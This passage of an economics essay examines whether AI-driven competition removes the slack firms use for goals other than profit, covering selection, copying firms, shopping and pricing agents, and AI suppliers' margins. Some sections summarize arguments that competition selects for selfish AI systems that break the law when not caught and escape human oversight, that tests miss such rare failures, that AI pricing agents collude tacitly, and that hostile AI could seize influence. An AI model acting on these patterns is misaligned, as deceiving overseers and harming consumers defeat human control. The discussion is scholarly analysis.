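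Schaffer points out in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can also gain by hurting its rivals more than itself. Suppose two firms each have costs of 40 per unit, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells 20, the price is 60 and each makes 400, and neither could make more by changing its output alone. If one raises its output to 30, the price falls to 50, and it makes 300 while its rival makes only 200. It has given up 100 of profit to cost its rival 200, which puts it ahead if survival depends on having more money than the competition. Competition can therefore reward a goal other than profit, though few people would want to protect this one.

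These proofs refute the idea that competition necessarily eliminates every firm that pursues goals besides profit. In these models, whether such a firm survives depends on how productive it is compared with its rivals, how patient its owner is, and what investors know. Because the economies are imaginary, the proofs can't establish how strictly competition selects among firms in a given industry.

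### If firms could copy themselves

Near the end of their paper, Dutta and Radner also consider what happens if others need time to imitate the most productive firm. However short the delay, firms will differ in the meantime, and some managers who don't maximize profit will find funding. The old argument that markets weed them out holds only if anyone can copy the best firm instantly, as many times as they like. But a shorter delay narrows the differences between firms, so managers gradually lose room to pursue goals other than profit as copying gets faster, well before it becomes instant.

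Companies are currently very hard to copy. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, argues in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that this is why they barely evolve. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and some fail, but a successful one can't reproduce. A company consists of people and their habits, so a new division or spin-off may have nothing of what made the parent good. As a result, large differences in efficiency last for decades, and the best-run company of fifty years ago has not been copied across the economy. Gwern thinks that, apart from gains from new technology, the average company is little more efficient than it was then.

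He adds that bankruptcy is a very crude signal. A company makes millions of decisions over many years, and in the end it either survives or fails. If it fails, nobody can tell from that alone whether the fault lay with the accountant, the location or the research budget. I would be surprised if an apprentice school that costs 1 percent of revenue decided the outcome in many cases, and the same crude selection that lets bad habits survive would also protect the school.

 

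AI could change this on both counts. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones is that AI firms can evolve. A company whose staff are software can copy a team that has worked well together, with its skills and shared habits intact, and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. It could also have its departments compete and give more money and computing power to the ones that perform best. Selection would then act on parts of a firm as well as the whole. A small office that a town depends on could survive for decades inside a profitable company that never looked at it closely, but it probably wouldn't last long if it had to compete with other departments for resources.

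The effect on slack depends heavily on who can copy the leader's workshop. Before AI, the three furniture makers had costs of 80, 90 and 100 and combined slack of 3,000 a year. If only the leader could copy its workshop, it would charge just under 90, serve everyone, and have slack of about 3,000. The total would barely change, but one firm would hold all of it. If anyone could copy the workshop, newcomers would push the price down to 80 and no firm would have any slack.

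Patel expects something closer to the first case. Once labor is easy to copy, he argues, a firm's advantage will lie in knowledge and data that its competitors don't have. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or run software with the same skills, and still not have Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data behind it. If he is right, a firm could copy itself almost at once while its rivals still needed years to imitate it. Dutta and Radner's condition for strict selection would then fail, because it requires that everyone can make the copies. But a leak or theft of the software could close the gap overnight, which could hardly happen with a company made up of people.

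### Fewer and larger rivals

If firms can grow by copying themselves, few may be left to compete. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a short post on an online forum for AI safety research, Dai (2019) notes that many industries favor large companies, which can spread their fixed costs over more sales. Companies still stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and much of that cost comes from the principal-agent problem. Dai argues that if all the workers were copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can, and all served the chief executive's aims, most of these costs would vanish and companies could grow much bigger.

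Monopolies in different industries would also gain by merging. If one company has a monopoly on aircraft engines and another on aircraft, each adds its own markup, so fewer planes are sold than either would like. A merged company would charge itself only what the engine costs to make. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason for mergers to stop before copies of a single AGI ran the whole economy.

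The same agency slack thus limits the size of firms and shelters the goals of their staff. Removing it would take away the foreman's hour, and might also eliminate the rivals whose pressure limited the chief executive's discretion. If it did, the chief executive could pursue almost any goal.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Dai's post, doubted that the effect would be so large. In his experience at large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand, not that he and his employer wanted different things. He argued that copies of one AI would share a goal but still have to tell one another what they were doing. Dai replied that a large company could run its divisions almost as separate firms and step in only where coordination was worthwhile, and Shah came to think that conflicting goals are the larger problem.

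Shah also pointed out that laws already stop companies from gaining too much power, and that monopolies often want to merge now but can't. Dai thought such laws exist partly because oversized companies make a country less efficient, so countries would have less reason to keep the laws once size became an advantage. He conceded that voters' fear of concentrated power is another reason for the laws, and that this reason would remain. Neither claimed much knowledge of competition law.

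Patel doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable either. He borrows Gwern's idea that planning inside a company is fast but can drift from reality, and that profit and loss in an outside market slowly correct it. A firm that had swallowed all its competitors would lose that check. Shah worried similarly about a company run as separate divisions, since they would no longer compete with other firms. Dai answered that headquarters could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost more than it was worth to the others. Shah replied that each division might become the only producer in its field, leaving headquarters with no alternative even if the division was inefficient, though he wasn't sure this would happen. Headquarters can't tell from accounts how cheaply someone else could do the job, so a division with no rival could keep a good deal of slack.

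Having fewer rivals doesn't always give a firm more slack. If two large firms can each make chairs for 50 and serve every customer, they might undercut one another until the price is 50, leaving neither any slack. Hundreds of small workshops with unequal costs and no capacity to expand would leave the lower-cost ones with comfortable margins. The lowest-cost firm's slack depends on whether any competitor or potential entrant has nearly the same costs and can expand, and on whether the two would compete on price rather than share the market.

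### Selection by people who look ahead

Competition might also change the goals of the AI systems inside firms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make these systems selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Natural selection needs only variation, differences in success, and a way for successful traits to carry over. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies use many different systems, drop those that do badly, and copy those that do well.

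Hendrycks gives the example of one company that tells its AI never to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI rarely needs to break the law, but it has more options, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hendrycks expects companies that insist on human oversight to lose to those that don't. In this report's terms, never breaking the law is a goal other than profit, and a firm needs slack to keep it because it means losing a few opportunities.

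In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions. Breeders have produced gentle, obedient animals by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but people who select with foresight can produce the traits they want. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human control, as feral animals do, would be a grave danger.

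They also deny that fierce competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers insist on safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are ruinous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had predicted that competition between suppliers would erode its safety.

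Their reply is a good answer to the claim that competition by itself breeds selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about the apprentice school. Airlines became safe because customers, courts and regulators made safety profitable, so safety of that kind needs no slack. A breeder who wants milk gets cows that give a lot of milk, and an investor who wants profit will get firms that give up everything else for it, with or without foresight. Boudry grants something like this in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he writes that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He blames the harm on human intentions such as profit-making, not on blind evolution. That distinction makes little difference to a smoker, or to a firm that would prefer to sell something milder.

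Foresight does help in another way. Practices can spread through an industry by imitation, without any firm closing, and people choose what to imitate. Unlike wild animals, they can see a harmful practice coming and agree to forbid it. Boudry also notes that animal breeders want different things. Medieval farmers produced many kinds of crops and dogs because thousands of them made their own choices, and he expects a similar variety of users to keep AI systems from converging on a single type. By the same reasoning, an economy whose owners want different things should keep a greater variety of firms than one in which a few large funds all want the highest return.

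In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less confident about human control. They argue that breeding can go wrong even when people are in charge, because people can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, and tests are bad at catching rare failures. A board choosing between two AI managers by a year's results would face a similar problem. One of them might be willing to break the law if it were sure of not getting caught, but have had no chance to that year. Its results would then look as good as the other's or slightly better.

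## Whether AI is making markets more competitive

In the furniture example, AI could shrink a firm's slack, enlarge it or shift it to the company that sells the software. Each outcome would affect the productivity and profits of real firms differently.

| If AI mainly | Best firms' productivity relative to the worst | Profit margins of firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| cuts every firm's costs by the same percentage | No change | No change |
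| brings weak firms close to the leader | Falls | Fall, most of all for the leader |
| helps the leader | Rises | Rise for the leader, while rivals may close |
| enriches its supplier | Little change | Flat or lower, while the supplier's profit rises |

A pandemic, tariffs and wars have also affected productivity and profits in recent years, so any match between this table and the data can only be rough.

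### Weaker workers and new firms

The best reason to expect AI to have a levelling effect is that it seems to help weak workers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. With it, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

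A randomized experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found something similar among people with different amounts of schooling. The more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Some of the gap remained partly because the more educated participants used the tool somewhat more effectively.

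But narrowing the gaps between workers doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between firms. Suppose a call center has two agents who resolve 8 and 12 issues an hour, and its rival has two who resolve 6 and 10. The first center buys an AI assistant, and its agents improve to 11 and 13. The gap between its agents has halved, but its average lead over the rival has doubled from 2 issues an hour to 4. The rival catches up only if it also buys the assistant and uses it equally well. A model in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same pattern, with pay differences narrowing inside firms and widening between them. Firms that start ahead gain more in absolute terms but less in percentage terms, so the gap between firms grows, but not without limit.

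New firms could bring prices down even if the old ones never catch up. Americans filed 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, the most in two decades of records, according to a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The small business boom* (2026). They filed another 501,609 in October 2026, 6 percent fewer than in September but still above the 2025 monthly average. But an application is only a request for a tax number. The Census Bureau expects 27,867 of October's applicants, fewer than 6 in 100, to start paying employees within four quarters, according to Nordqvist's *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (2026).

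Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that business applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20 percent since early 2025, while applications from firms likely to employ people have hardly changed. Nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology and finance. Some of the rest came from a tax change that pushed people who sell on sites like Etsy and eBay to register, and registering a business that already exists doesn't add competition.

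Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, come closer to isolating the effect of AI. They ranked industries by how much of their work consists of tasks that people bring to Anthropic's Claude, then compared startup formation before and after the release of ChatGPT. The industries most exposed to AI gained 20 percent more startups than the others. These startups had about a quarter fewer employees, but total employment in new firms still rose by 7 percent. More of them appeared in places with little venture capital, which suggests that starting a company had become cheaper.

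Gallacher (2026) also finds that business applications grew faster in sectors more exposed to AI, though he cannot rule out other trends in those sectors. The effect appeared in early 2023, faded the next year, then returned and grew until March 2026. Studies of other countries find similar effects. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) finds that small areas of China that had AI patents before 2020 registered more small firms after ChatGPT's release. The effect disappears when the patents are assigned to areas at random, as it should if the link is real.

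Whether these newcomers threaten an established firm's slack depends on how good their products are and how many customers they can serve. Kim and Kang, in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, looked at more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Solo founders accounted for a disproportionate share of the surge in launches after ChatGPT's release, but teams still dominated the top ranks. Many of the startups that Bena and colleagues studied sell new AI products, so they may be creating new markets instead of cutting prices in existing ones.

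New competitors should matter first in software, because programmers' pay is a large part of the cost of a new product. Andy Tang, a partner at the investment firm Draper Associates, told Fortune (2026) that the startups he had spoken to the month before were cutting their engineering teams by a third on average, and that they often got three to five times as much code from money spent on AI as from money spent on hiring. An established software company whose margin depends on the cost of rewriting its product should face more competition soon. A company is less exposed if its customers stay because their records and habits are tied to its system, since cheaper code doesn't make those easier to move. Tang's figures come from one investor's conversations and cover only startups' spending, so they are weak evidence of what older companies can still charge.

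### Leaders and laggards

Productivity varied widely between firms before AI. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey of research on these differences found that within a narrowly defined manufacturing industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of productivity gets 1.92 times as much output from the same inputs as a firm at the 10th. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) takes this figure as its starting point. If both firms pay the same prices for their inputs and the more productive one spends 80 to make a chair, the other spends about 154. Gaps this large give the leading firms plenty of slack to spend on goals other than profit, and leave a lot of room for AI to narrow them.

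So far, larger firms are using AI more. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, against fewer than 20 percent of firms with up to four. Use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with 20 employees or more, and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows much the same pattern on August 9, its latest date. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share at 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. But 57 percent of all firms that use AI use it in no more than three parts of the business.

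Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, matched public companies with accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organizations. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-adopter. Adopters also tended to earn more per employee before they bought the product. Companies in the top 5 percent of their sector by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt it. Among adopters, though, larger companies used it less per employee.

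These figures count a company that uses another supplier's AI as a non-adopter. OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors, though their main finding agrees with the Census Bureau's. The figures show that firms already ahead started using AI sooner. Starting sooner is an advantage only if the other firms can't buy the same product later and catch up.

The gap in how intensively firms use AI may be growing as well. Datasaur (2026), a software vendor, cites an OpenAI figure that the top tenth of firms now generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. But OpenAI selects the top tenth again every month, so the firms in it may change. The measure also counts all the text the models produce, regardless of its value, so a firm could rank high by generating reports that nobody reads.

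Evidence on returns is thinner. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that profitability fell and then rose among large companies that had built AI deeply into their work, with little effect on their productivity. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that more than half of their firms had invested in AI, while many smaller firms were only beginning. A later column, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), explains that the executives' answers suggest the gains come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

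That last finding matters because the slack argument rests on the assumption that AI works by removing waste. A furniture maker that uses AI to design a chair nobody else sells earns more than a normal profit on it. Its foreman may still have his unrecorded hour, and its managers have more money for an apprentice school. A rival that loses customers to the new chair has less slack. If most gains from AI are of this sort, AI shifts slack between firms more than it reduces the total.

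Two other findings suggest that leading firms could stay ahead. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace productivity gains from AI to firm-specific knowledge that workers build up on the job. A rival can't get that knowledge by subscribing to the same AI model. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the top firms are hiring a rising share of the people with AI skills.

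### What profits suggest

If AI had already removed firms' advantages over one another, profit margins should be falling, but they aren't. In *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, Baker (2026) reports that after-tax profits reached 12.2 percent of American GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7 percent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000. Tully (2026), in *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average*, gives a higher figure and doubts that profits can keep growing faster than the economy.

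The increase reaches ordinary companies too. *The Surprising Resilience of Corporate Profit Margins* (2026), by Anna Kovner and Lorelei Lin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that the median public company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, rose by about 3 percentage points in a decade. Average margins also grew by more than 10 percent within each of the five largest industries, so the economy's shift toward high-margin services can't be the only cause. The sample leaves out private firms, which include most of the small workshops.

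Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, and the longer trend goes back further. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites an estimate that the average firm charged 21 percent more than the cost of making one more unit in 1980 and 61 percent more in recent years. A few firms with very high markups account for most of the rise. Sales also became more concentrated in leading firms in most sectors. This pattern looks like the case in which the leader pulls ahead, but it began decades before chatbots could have contributed to it.

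Markups overstate slack, though. A software company may spend a lot to write a program and almost nothing to make each extra copy, so it needs a large markup to survive. Concentration is an even worse guide to slack. When a national chain opens a store in a small town, its share of national sales rises, but the town's shoppers have one more store to choose from. From 1990 to 2014, national concentration rose while local concentration fell.

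The record profits of 2026 also have sources other than AI, and AI contributes to them in a way unrelated to its customers' efficiency. By Baker's figures, profits rose 590 percent in fossil fuels between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 303 percent in computers and electronics and 270 percent in information. In food processing they rose 47.5 percent, slightly less than in the economy as a whole.

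Part of the boom in electronics profits comes from accounting. If a cloud company pays 100 for chips that cost 40 to make and spreads the expense over five years, the chipmaker records a profit of 60 in the first year, while the cloud company records a cost of only 20. Their combined profits rise by 40, although neither has yet saved anyone any work. If data center spending slows, this effect will reverse.

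Still, high profits are evidence against a strong version of the slack argument. Companies as a group have more money than they have had in decades, and nobody has yet forced them to pass it on to customers. Any squeeze on goals other than profit in 2026 is therefore more likely to come from owners, as at Block, or to fall on particular industries and small firms in ways that don't show up in the totals.

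### Shopping agents and pricing software

Gruber's hospitals lost their rent when insurers began to compare prices on patients' behalf. AI systems that shop for their users could have the same effect in any market where comparing offers is tedious. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses the example of hiring a caterer. The customer's AI could make searching easier by checking details that would otherwise take a phone call, and more informative by finding problems that would otherwise come to light when the food arrives. Both changes would make it easier to leave a caterer who charges more than the food is worth, including one who does so to train young cooks.

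How far prices would fall is less clear. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform with two sellers. Adding an AI shopping agent always lowers one seller's price and profit, but the other seller's price may not fall, depending on the model's parameters.

Sellers can also make comparison harder, for example by splitting a price of 100 into 70 plus a delivery charge, a service fee and a discount for members. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) sets up a test in which two sellers present the same amounts differently to an AI buyer, and it tracks both the buyer's mistakes and the sellers' gains. Shopping agents also have biases. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work in which platforms and sellers each learn to exploit these biases, and consumers lose out without any agreement between the two. The friction that AI removes for buyers could therefore return in another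 form.

Software that sets prices may be making markets less competitive. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs, which try out prices and track what each one earns, can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. A program may learn that cutting its price wins customers at first but then leads to a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes later work by Sara Fish and colleagues, who tested whether language models behave the same way when they set prices repeatedly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) calls it remarkable that independent AI agents can arrive at such high prices, but also predicts that agents with low search costs will sharpen competition.

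Suppose two sellers split a profit of 20 a week equally while both keep their prices high. Either could undercut the other and take the whole 20 for one week, but a price war would then leave both with no profit. Let d be the value today of a dollar next week. Keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − d) in total and undercutting is worth 20, so high prices last only if d is at least 1/2. With four sellers, each gets 5 a week, and d has to be at least 3/4.

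High prices are harder to sustain among many sellers, and one impatient seller can end them for everybody. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) makes this point about AI pricing agents. Real companies use different models with different instructions and different information about their rivals, which makes collusion less stable than in experiments that pair identical agents. This protection against collusion would weaken if the whole industry rented the same model.

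Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing software can weaken competition outside the laboratory too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews several studies. One found that in local duopolies of German gas stations, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. On Amazon, sellers' automatic repricing shows patterns consistent with tacit collusion. Another study found that when one seller has faster pricing technology than the others, all sellers' prices rise.

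For now, field studies support the worry that pricing software raises prices, while the case that shopping agents lower them rests mostly on models and simulations. Pricing software creates slack that doesn't come from inefficiency. The gas station's extra margin is a rent that its customers pay, and its owner could spend it on a better wage for the night shift as easily as on himself. If shopping agents become common and work well, they would push that rent down, and the net effect could go either way in a given market.

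### What the suppliers keep

Most firms that use AI rent it from a supplier, according to the version of the Baslandze survey column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. There are some signs that a supplier can charge them a high price. In late May 2026, Anthropic earned about 42 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, but handled about 11 percent of the text, so it charged roughly six times the other suppliers' average price per unit of text.

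Anthropic's strongest models cost $25 to $30 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text slightly shorter than a word), while DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 9 to 18 cents, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Anthropic described its business customers as "surprisingly price-insensitive" in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Customers who pay that much more presumably get something for it. A company that saves $1,000 of staff time with a $30 request has little reason to look hard for a cheaper one, and it keeps the other $970 until competition forces it to give up the gain.

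So far, the developers have earned a great deal of revenue and kept little of it. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month in March 2026, and that Anthropic's sales in May were running at more than $47 billion a year. But in 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Nearly half of that revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which kept about 16 percent of those sales as fees. Anthropic's earnings have improved since then. Peterson also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 through 2030.

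Investors expect the developers to keep much more later. In the spring, they valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, and Peterson calculated how much revenue would justify those valuations. If investors want a 15 percent annual return and a quarter of mature revenue becomes free cash, the two companies together would need $2.79 trillion a year after ten years. If investors accept 10 percent and 40 percent of revenue becomes free cash, the companies would need $733 billion a year.

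Whether that is plausible depends on how much the world spends on AI. Suppose customers spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036. In the first case, the two companies would have to collect 56 percent of it, and many firms that use AI would be working largely for the benefit of its suppliers. In the second case, they would have to collect 15 percent, so most of the spending would go to other companies, and users would still keep any savings beyond what they paid for AI.

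Price competition may stop the developers from collecting that much. Companies such as DeepSeek release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Peterson notes that some customers already switch between providers of the same open model to save money. On the platform of the cloud company Vercel, the volume of text from OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while its value at published prices rose only about 15 percent.

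AI developers have also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and a good part of what their customers pay goes to cloud companies and chipmakers. The 303 percent rise in computer and electronics profits is consistent with this, although the category also includes firms with no connection to AI. If the gain from AI ends up with these suppliers, their managers may have the most new room to pursue goals other than profit, even though most users of AI never deal with those companies.

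The form of the fee also affects competition. Peterson cites work by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton showing that a charge per use raises the production costs of firms that adopt AI, while an access fee can make it unprofitable to adopt AI or enter a market. An access fee of 1,000 a year adds 10 to the cost of each chair in a workshop that makes 100 chairs, and 1 in a factory that makes 1,000. If AI saves each of them 5 per chair, the factory buys it and the workshop doesn't. The factory can then cut its price by up to 4 without earning less per chair, and a workshop that used to break even has to cut costs to match it, perhaps by letting an apprentice go.

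## Goals that survive without slack

Even a firm without slack or generous owners can afford goals that pay for themselves. A workshop that has to match a factory's price may stop training apprentices, but it will keep sanding its chairs smooth because customers would notice if it didn't. The claim that nothing will replace the lost slack therefore matters only for goals that don't pay for themselves.

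Competition doesn't threaten goals that raise profit, and sometimes it strengthens them. The companies Flammer studied did more for employees and customers when imports grew. But such goals last only while they are profitable, which depends on who has money. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said in 2025 that markets satisfy people's preferences in proportion to what those people can spend. Paying passengers can make an airline careful, but uninsured patients in California had no such influence over a hospital.

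Some other goals cost so little that competition would take a long time to remove them. In Blume and Easley's model, if one owner earned 6 percent a year and a rival earned 10 percent, her capital would halve relative to the rival's about every 19 years. If her goal lowered her return only to 9.9 percent, halving would take about 760 years. Even if AI shortened the cycle of investment and sale from a year to a month, halving would take 63 years, and few firms last that long.

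An apprentice school is different because each additional apprentice costs a lot. Training one takes up a joiner's afternoons, however many apprentices the joiner has taught before. Free hospital care is also expensive for each additional patient. Slack matters most for goals with this kind of recurring cost.

### When the goal itself gets cheaper

AI could move some goals out of the expensive group. Suppose a joiner who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes inspecting each finished chair, which costs $10. A camera and an AI system might do the inspection for 10 cents. When AI brought the weaker furniture makers up to the leader's level, the leader's slack fell from $20 to $2 per chair. That is too little to pay for the joiner's inspection but more than enough for the AI inspection.

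Serving small groups could get even cheaper, because most of the cost is the same however many people benefit. A chair for people with a rare hip condition might need $2,000 of design work, which adds $100 to the cost of each chair if 20 people buy one. If AI does the design for $40, it adds $2. The same applies to a manual in a language that few customers read. A firm with very little slack could then help people whom a firm with plenty of slack used to turn away.

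These figures are invented, and real savings could be smaller. AI also creates new things to check, as the Danish workers found. And AI can do little to lower the cost of a goal that consists of a person's time. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, points out that where incomes are roughly equal, a parent has to work about an hour to pay for an hour of a nanny's time. He doubts that most people would pay that much when a machine could do the job far better. An owner who believes that only a joiner can teach joinery has the same problem.

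### Competing first and spending later

Even a goal that takes many resources may put a competitor at very little disadvantage if the goal can wait until the competition is over. Shulman argued this in a 2012 blog post about two imaginary civilizations that begin colonizing the universe from nearby stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would claim almost exactly as much territory as the Locusts, because they could also expand at close to full speed and wait to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies within their range.

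Until that point, keeping the goal requires little more than the space to store it. A probe that builds copies of itself at each new star has to carry an AI system and enormous databases. An instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that data, and because data is a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman guessed that it might slow travel by only a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts cover 10 billion light-years, and chance events such as meteorite strikes would make a bigger difference.

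This works only if the race ends, which it would because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light-years are close enough to reach. If there were always more galaxies to claim, even a difference of a trillionth would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones. The instruction also has to stay intact during the journey. Shulman thought it would, because computers can compare copies of a file and correct errors far more reliably than living things can correct their genes.

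Robin Hanson, whose work on colonization races Shulman drew on, accepted the argument on the condition that the patient side first competes as aggressively as everyone else, which takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. Another reader noted that the Eudaimonians must also defend what they have taken. If defense takes a lot of resources, it could use up those they meant to devote to happy lives.

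A firm could try the same strategy. Suppose two firms each start with capital of 100 and earn 10 percent a year. One spends 4 percent of its capital on an apprentice school every year and reinvests the rest of its earnings, while its rival reinvests everything. After 30 years the firm with the school has about 574 and its rival has about 1,745. If the rival then starts putting 4 percent a year into a school, it can spend about 70 a year, compared with 23 at the other firm, but it will have trained no apprentices in the first 30 years. Waiting makes sense for an owner who wants to endow a hospital someday, but much less for one who wants to keep a craft alive, since the craft may die out if a generation of joiners goes untrained.

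Market competition also has no end point after which a firm can safely spend on goals other than profit. A firm that waits until year 30 to start spending still has rivals in year 31, and by then the people running it may no longer care about the goals it was saving for.

AI could at least help a firm preserve its purpose. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government could make a constitution last indefinitely. It could train an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, store copies in several places, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still follow the constitution. A founder could do something similar with a promise to open a school. The method would preserve a bad goal just as well, as in Forethought's example of a Stalin who fills his government with copies of himself.

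A goal that never changes can still lose out to other goals. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. A power that never dies could impose its values, or competition could select the values that compete best. An AI system that remembers the founder's promise protects the firm from managers who forget it, but not from a rival that never made such a promise.

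### Copying the winner

The Eudaimonians succeed by doing almost everything the Locusts do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalized this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which concerns AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources and power that are useful for many different goals.

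The name comes from the mathematics of games. In tic-tac-toe, an extra mark on the board never hurts a player. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that method herself. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a method.

If the assumption is true, everyone keeps roughly the share of influence they start with. Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and a hostile AI system controls 1 percent. The people could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI system, and each group could copy the system's strategy. On average, people would end up with 99 percent of the influence.

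Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument. In the comments, Wei Dai questioned whether people could steal strategies so easily, because they can't copy a subtle strategy they don't understand, and an AI system that defers to its owner's wishes will repeat her mistakes. Christiano worried that some people would give their resources to a hostile system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

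Applied to firms, the assumption means a workshop that runs a school can buy the same software and copy every method of a rival that doesn't, and differ only in how it spends its profit. Copying keeps the workshop from falling behind, but it earns no more than its rival. In a trade where competition has pushed the price down to cost, that profit is only the return investors require. This leaves no slack, so the owners have to pay for the school.

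### Rivals who won't make a deal

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith examined when this kind of copying fails. He distinguished the people who do a job from the values their work serves. A guard hired to protect a parent's children, for example, serves the parent's values. Carlsmith expects AI to outcompete people at almost every kind of work in the long run, but human values could stay competitive if AI systems serve those values, as robots could by building chairs for an owner who cares about apprentices.

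He also distinguished two problems that he thought Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" did not separate clearly enough. In some contests, everyone ends up worse off than necessary. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and an agreement solves the problem if they can trust each other. In others, competition favors some values over others even when nothing is wasted, and an agreement may be impossible because one side likes the way things are going.

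Suppose two workshop owners each spend 5 on an apprentice school that the owner values at 8. If one drops her school and uses the savings to cut her prices, she takes 10 from her rival in lost customers and gives up something worth 8, so she is 2 better off. If her rival has already dropped his school, she loses 10 by keeping hers and only 8 by dropping it too. So both drop their schools, the savings go to customers through lower prices, and each owner ends up 8 worse off than before. Both would sign a contract to keep the schools, but a competition authority might object because customers would pay more.

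If one owner doesn't care about apprentices, she won't sign a contract requiring her to run a school, because it would cost her 5 and give her nothing she wants. Only a rule she can't refuse would then save the schools.

Carlsmith's extreme example is a rival like Shulman's Locusts, which want growth for its own sake and nothing else. He compared them with an AI system that wants only to make paper clips, a standard example in AI safety. That system would gladly agree not to burn galaxies for a little extra speed, because it wants to turn them into paper clips. Locusts wouldn't agree, because they want to burn each galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

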